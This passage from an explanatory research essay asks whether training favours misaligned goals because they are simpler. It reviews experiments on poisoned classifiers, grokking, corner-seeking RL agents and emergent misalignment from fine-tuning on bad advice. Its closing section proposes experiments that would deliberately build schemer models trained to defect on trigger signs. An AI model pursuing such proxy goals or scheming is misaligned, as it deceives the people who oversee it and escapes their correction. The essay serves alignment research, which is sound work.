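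But a poisoned network is complex because it has to memorise which images are poison, which a schemer may not have to do. The network must answer correctly on the training images and wrongly on similar images from the poison set, and no general rule separates the two sets. If 5,000 out of 50,000 images were poison, picking them out would take about 23,000 bits. The poisoned network therefore resembles the lookup table in the cow example, and the result concerns overfitting. A classifier that uses the colour of the ground doesn't need to store a list of images, and its volume could well be larger than that of a classifier that uses the animal's shape.

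For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its losses on the poison images and on ordinary held-out images began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison term at first just slowed the network's learning. A network can therefore look simple because it has not learned much yet, so comparing networks at different stages of training is risky.

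The comparison uses one network of each kind, and the estimates are noisy. Without the correction, one outlier among 1,000 sampled directions determined the normal network's estimate. Under an extremely strict limit on changes in behaviour (a millionth of a nat), rounding errors made the poisoned network's estimated volume collapse.

A difference in volume also doesn't directly give the odds that training will produce one network rather than the other. Scherlis and Belrose split those odds into the ratio of the two regions' volumes under the starting distribution and a factor for how densely training fills each region relative to its volume. Their experiment estimated only the volumes, and they had to change the loss to get the poisoned network at all.

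### Circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise

Grokking, in which a network improves on new data late in training, lets researchers compare memorising and generalising within one network. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that such a network can form two circuits, or parts that each carry out a computation: one that memorises the training examples and one that computes a general rule. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient.

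A circuit's efficiency can be measured by the size of the logits (the scores a network turns into probabilities) it produces for a given weight norm. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by making the correct answers' logits larger, while weight decay pushes the norm down. Training therefore gradually strengthens the circuit that produces larger logits for the same norm, and test accuracy rises when the circuit that generalises becomes dominant.

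The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the data grow, because it has more to store. Suppose that, to reach a certain confidence, it needs a squared norm of 0.1 per training example, while the general circuit needs 100 however many examples there are. The memorising circuit then needs less than the general circuit with 500 examples (50) but more with 2,000 (200). The two need the same squared norm at a critical size of 1,000 examples.

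Varma and colleagues derived four new predictions from this account and confirmed them. One was that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it is trained further on a data set below the critical size. They observed this, with test accuracy falling from perfect to low, and called it "ungrokking". Near the critical size, they found "semi-grokking", in which the delayed improvement stops at partial accuracy. Because the account predicted behaviour that nobody had reported before, it is more convincing than an explanation fitted to known results.

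This is good evidence that, with enough data, memorising is less efficient than using a general rule. But a wrong rule that works throughout training could be just as efficient as the intended one. Jeffares and colleagues also found that the weight norm is an unreliable guide to complexity outside these experiments.

One measure of flatness, the curvature summed over all directions, can also fail to distinguish memorising solutions from generalising ones. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) constructs solutions of both kinds for which this sum is exactly equal. Yet a training method designed to find flat regions sped up grokking where it already occurred, and a stronger push towards flatness sped it up more, until the method's approximation broke down. The counterexample does not automatically apply to the local learning coefficient, which depends on how many directions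 the loss constrains, not on how steep they are.

### One training set, two multiplication tables

Another grokking experiment used training data that fit two rules equally well. Each rule was a group, which is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third and obeys a few laws.

Two different groups on the numbers 0 to 3 can give the same answer for 12 of the 16 possible pairs. The first group's operation adds two numbers and subtracts 4 if the total is 4 or more. The second's adds them in binary without carrying. The answers differ only when both numbers are odd. For instance, 1 and 1 make 2 in the first group and 0 in the second. A network trained on the 12 shared answers could learn either group.

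The researchers trained 10,000 small networks on the answers shared by two groups of 24 elements. One was S₄, the group of rearrangements of four objects, and the other was A₄ × Z₂. At the end of training, they estimated each network's local learning coefficient:

| What the network learned | Share of networks | Typical local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| S₄ | 6.5% | Lowest |
| A₄ × Z₂ | 0.5% | Higher |
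| Neither group | 93% | Highest, with many exceptions |

The networks learned the group with the lower coefficient 13 times as often as the other, which fits a preference for simplicity. But the networks that learned S₄ also tended to have a lower training loss and a smaller weight norm. The coefficient and the training loss were so closely correlated that the experiment could not separate a preference for simple solutions from a preference for lower loss.

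If training worked like Bayesian learning and the losses were equal, a difference of only about 0.45 between the complexity coefficients would explain these odds of 13 to one with about 300 examples. Estimates of the coefficients would therefore have to be very precise to predict how often networks learn each group.

Other pairs of groups gave mixed results. With two groups of 120 elements, about 4 networks in 100 learned one and 6 learned the other, too few to show a preference. With another pair, the networks that learned a group always learned the one in which the order of combining two elements makes no difference, which seems simpler. The researchers could not find a measure of a group's own complexity that consistently predicted which one the networks learned.

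In one version, the networks trained on a random 60% of the shared answers. They always went on to get the remaining shared answers right, but only some learned either group in full. The networks did not overfit, and their accuracy on new examples of the same kind did not determine how they answered the other pairs.

Networks that learned the right rule first did not always keep it either. The researchers took networks that had fully learned one group of 120 elements and trained them further on only the answers that group shared with the other group. About 7% of the networks partly lost the original group, while still getting every shared answer right.

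### Two rules for matching brackets

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. "(()())" is correct, but "())(" is not, because its second closing bracket comes before the opening bracket it needs. The training data left out all sequences that, like "())(", have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore achieve perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts, which is a natural proxy for correct nesting.

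The sequences left out of training show which rule a network has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), who designed the task, found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that the nesting rule generally takes longer to learn. Only three of their transformers applied it to all the left-out sequences.

Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change the local learning coefficient of networks that followed each rule. "Almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, made the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" sequences, whose counts differ by two and which tend to have closing brackets too early, seemed to make the counting rule more complex. Both rules reject both kinds of sequence, so neither kind indicates which rule is right.

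They then replaced part of the training data with extra examples of one kind and trained 100 new networks on each data set. The table gives the average share of the left-out sequences that the networks correctly rejected:

| Training data | Correctly rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. Both rules fit these sequences perfectly, so adding them cannot change which rule has the shorter total in the two-part code, but it did change which rule the networks learned. The local learning coefficient allows for this because it depends on how tightly the data constrain the weights, and different examples constrain each rule differently. Developers might therefore be able to discourage a wrong rule even without examples on which it fails.

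The measurements only partly confirmed the theory. As intended, "almost nested" sequences raised the coefficient of networks that checked nesting and hardly affected those that counted. But the "almost equal" sequences, which were supposed to make counting more complex, lowered the coefficient for all the networks. The drop was largest for those that checked nesting, so the balance still shifted towards nesting, though not for the expected reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a method that assumes tiny ones.

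A simpler possible explanation is that training favours whichever rule gets the added examples right sooner. A network that checks nesting has to follow an "almost nested" sequence nearly to the end before it finds a mistake. To show that complexity itself makes the difference, researchers would need to change the coefficients without changing how quickly networks learn the examples.

### Agents that head for the corner

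*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measured the complexity of agents that pursue something like a goal. It used a simpler version of the cheese game from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, with an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of levels and in a random place in the others.

They extended the local learning coefficient to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the reward an agent misses out on. During training, agents typically spent a long time in one pattern of behaviour and then switched quickly to another. These are the averages over 25 agents:

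| Behaviour | Local learning coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Heads for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The agents that headed for the corner were much less complex than those that headed for the cheese. Elliott and colleagues point out that if training had stopped at that stage, the agent would have been misaligned, because its designer probably wanted it to seek the cheese. This is the most direct evidence that an agent with the wrong goal can use fewer effective parameters than one with the intended goal.

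But the corner-seeking agents also earned less reward, because they missed the cheese in many levels. They were at an earlier stage of learning, like the poisoned classifier when it still had the larger volume. So the measurement doesn't show which goal would be simpler among agents that earn the same reward.

In the idealised theory, a simple policy with higher regret stays ahead as long as

*n* / ln *n* < (difference in coefficient) / (difference in regret)

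where *n* is the number of episodes. The coefficients of the last two behaviours differ by about 203. If their regret differed by 0.05, the learner would switch to the cheese after about 43,000 episodes. If the regret were equal, it would never switch. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how closely ordinary training follows this theory.

The coefficient also fell gradually during the last stage, while the agents' behaviour hardly changed. The researchers attribute this fall to the agents learning simpler ways to represent the same policy. Two agents with the same goal can therefore differ in complexity merely because one has trained for longer.

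### Narrow and broad misalignment in language models

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to compare two bad solutions. In the earlier example with invented lengths, "malicious" was a shorter description than "malicious only when coding". Soligo, Turner and colleagues had previously caused emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter. In an ICLR 2026 paper, they tested whether something similar is true of real models.

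Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject produced broadly misaligned models. Models gave bad advice only on that subject when the loss also penalised changes in behaviour on other subjects, measured as the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models. This shows that a narrow solution exists and that ordinary fine-tuning tends not to find it.

The broad solution achieved a lower loss on the bad advice than the narrow one at the same norm, and it was more stable when perturbed. Both results suggest that broad misalignment is the more efficient way to fit the bad advice. The narrow solution may look somewhat worse than it is, since the penalty could have stopped training from finding the best narrow fit.

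Both solutions are misaligned, so the result does not show that misalignment is simpler than alignment. A well-behaved assistant fits the bad advice poorly, so it was never a plausible solution for those data. By the same reasoning, training on good advice might produce a broadly well-behaved assistant rather than one that behaves well on a single subject.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that, among fine-tuned language models with the same loss, those in sharper regions of the loss landscape did slightly worse on a general test of following instructions (a correlation of −0.19) and better on the task they had trained on (+0.34). Across eight models trained with two different optimisers, the correlation between sharpness and the general test score was −0.71. Eight models is a small sample, and the test measures ability, so a model with bad goals could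 score just as well.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether misaligned goals need more parameters, researchers would have to compare networks that do equally well in training, some with the intended goal and some with a wrong one. No published study appears to have made this comparison. The bracket experiment comes closest, since both rules fit the training data perfectly, but it tested rules for classifying short sequences, not goals.

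The cheese game could supply a first version. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese earn exactly the same reward. The experiment would have four steps:

1. **Produce both kinds of agent.** Agents trained only on such levels learn to seek the corner. To get cheese-seekers, researchers could start with the cheese in random places, then move it to the corner for the rest of training. The corner-seekers should train for equally long, because the coefficient can fall with further training.
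2. **Check their goals at the end.** Some agents may lose the intended goal in the second phase, as some networks lost the group they had learned. Levels with the cheese elsewhere would reveal this.
3. **Measure their complexity.** Researchers would estimate the local learning coefficient on the training levels, and local volume both there and on levels with the cheese elsewhere.
4. **Count how often each goal arises.** They would train many more agents from random starting weights, without steering them towards either goal, and see whether the simpler goal is more common.

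The third step needs two measures because they could disagree, as they could for a schemer. The local learning coefficient would largely ignore weights that matter only when the cheese is elsewhere, while local volume, measured on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, would include them. The learning coefficient would be evidence about which goal training favours, and local volume about whether an inspector could tell the agents apart.

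The experiment would need about 180 agents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 in the average coefficient at the usual 5% significance threshold. This assumes that the estimates would vary as much as they did for Elliott and colleagues' cheese-seekers. A difference of 25 is the most that a schemer's goal might save, by Carlsmith's estimate. More agents would reduce the random error, but not any bias in the estimator that differs between the two kinds of agent.

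The researchers would need to test more than one wrong goal. The corner is probably simpler to represent than the cheese, so a lower coefficient for networks that seek the corner would be unsurprising. They would also need to test proxies that are harder to describe than the intended goal, such as a different location for each of 100 wall patterns. If the coefficient rose and fell with the complexity of the proxy, there would be no general answer to whether misaligned goals are simpler than intended ones.

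Researchers could fine-tune many copies of one pretrained language model on conversations where the helpful answer is also the one that pleases the user, then sort the copies by how they answer when the two conflict. Wang and Murfet report that in 2025 Urdshals, Murfet and colleagues measured local learning coefficients in models on the scale of a billion weights, so the measurement is feasible. But the fine-tuned copies would differ from one another much less than networks trained from scratch, so any difference in the coefficient between the groups would be harder to detect.

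Schemers are the hardest case because researchers would probably have to build them. Training a model to defect in response to certain signs adds examples that an aligned model never sees, and those examples could make the model more complex, as the poison images did for the classifier. A fair comparison would include a third group of models, trained to respond to the same signs with something harmless. If the schemers were more complex than the aligned models but no more complex than this third group, the extra complexity would come from the added exception rather than from the schemers' goal.
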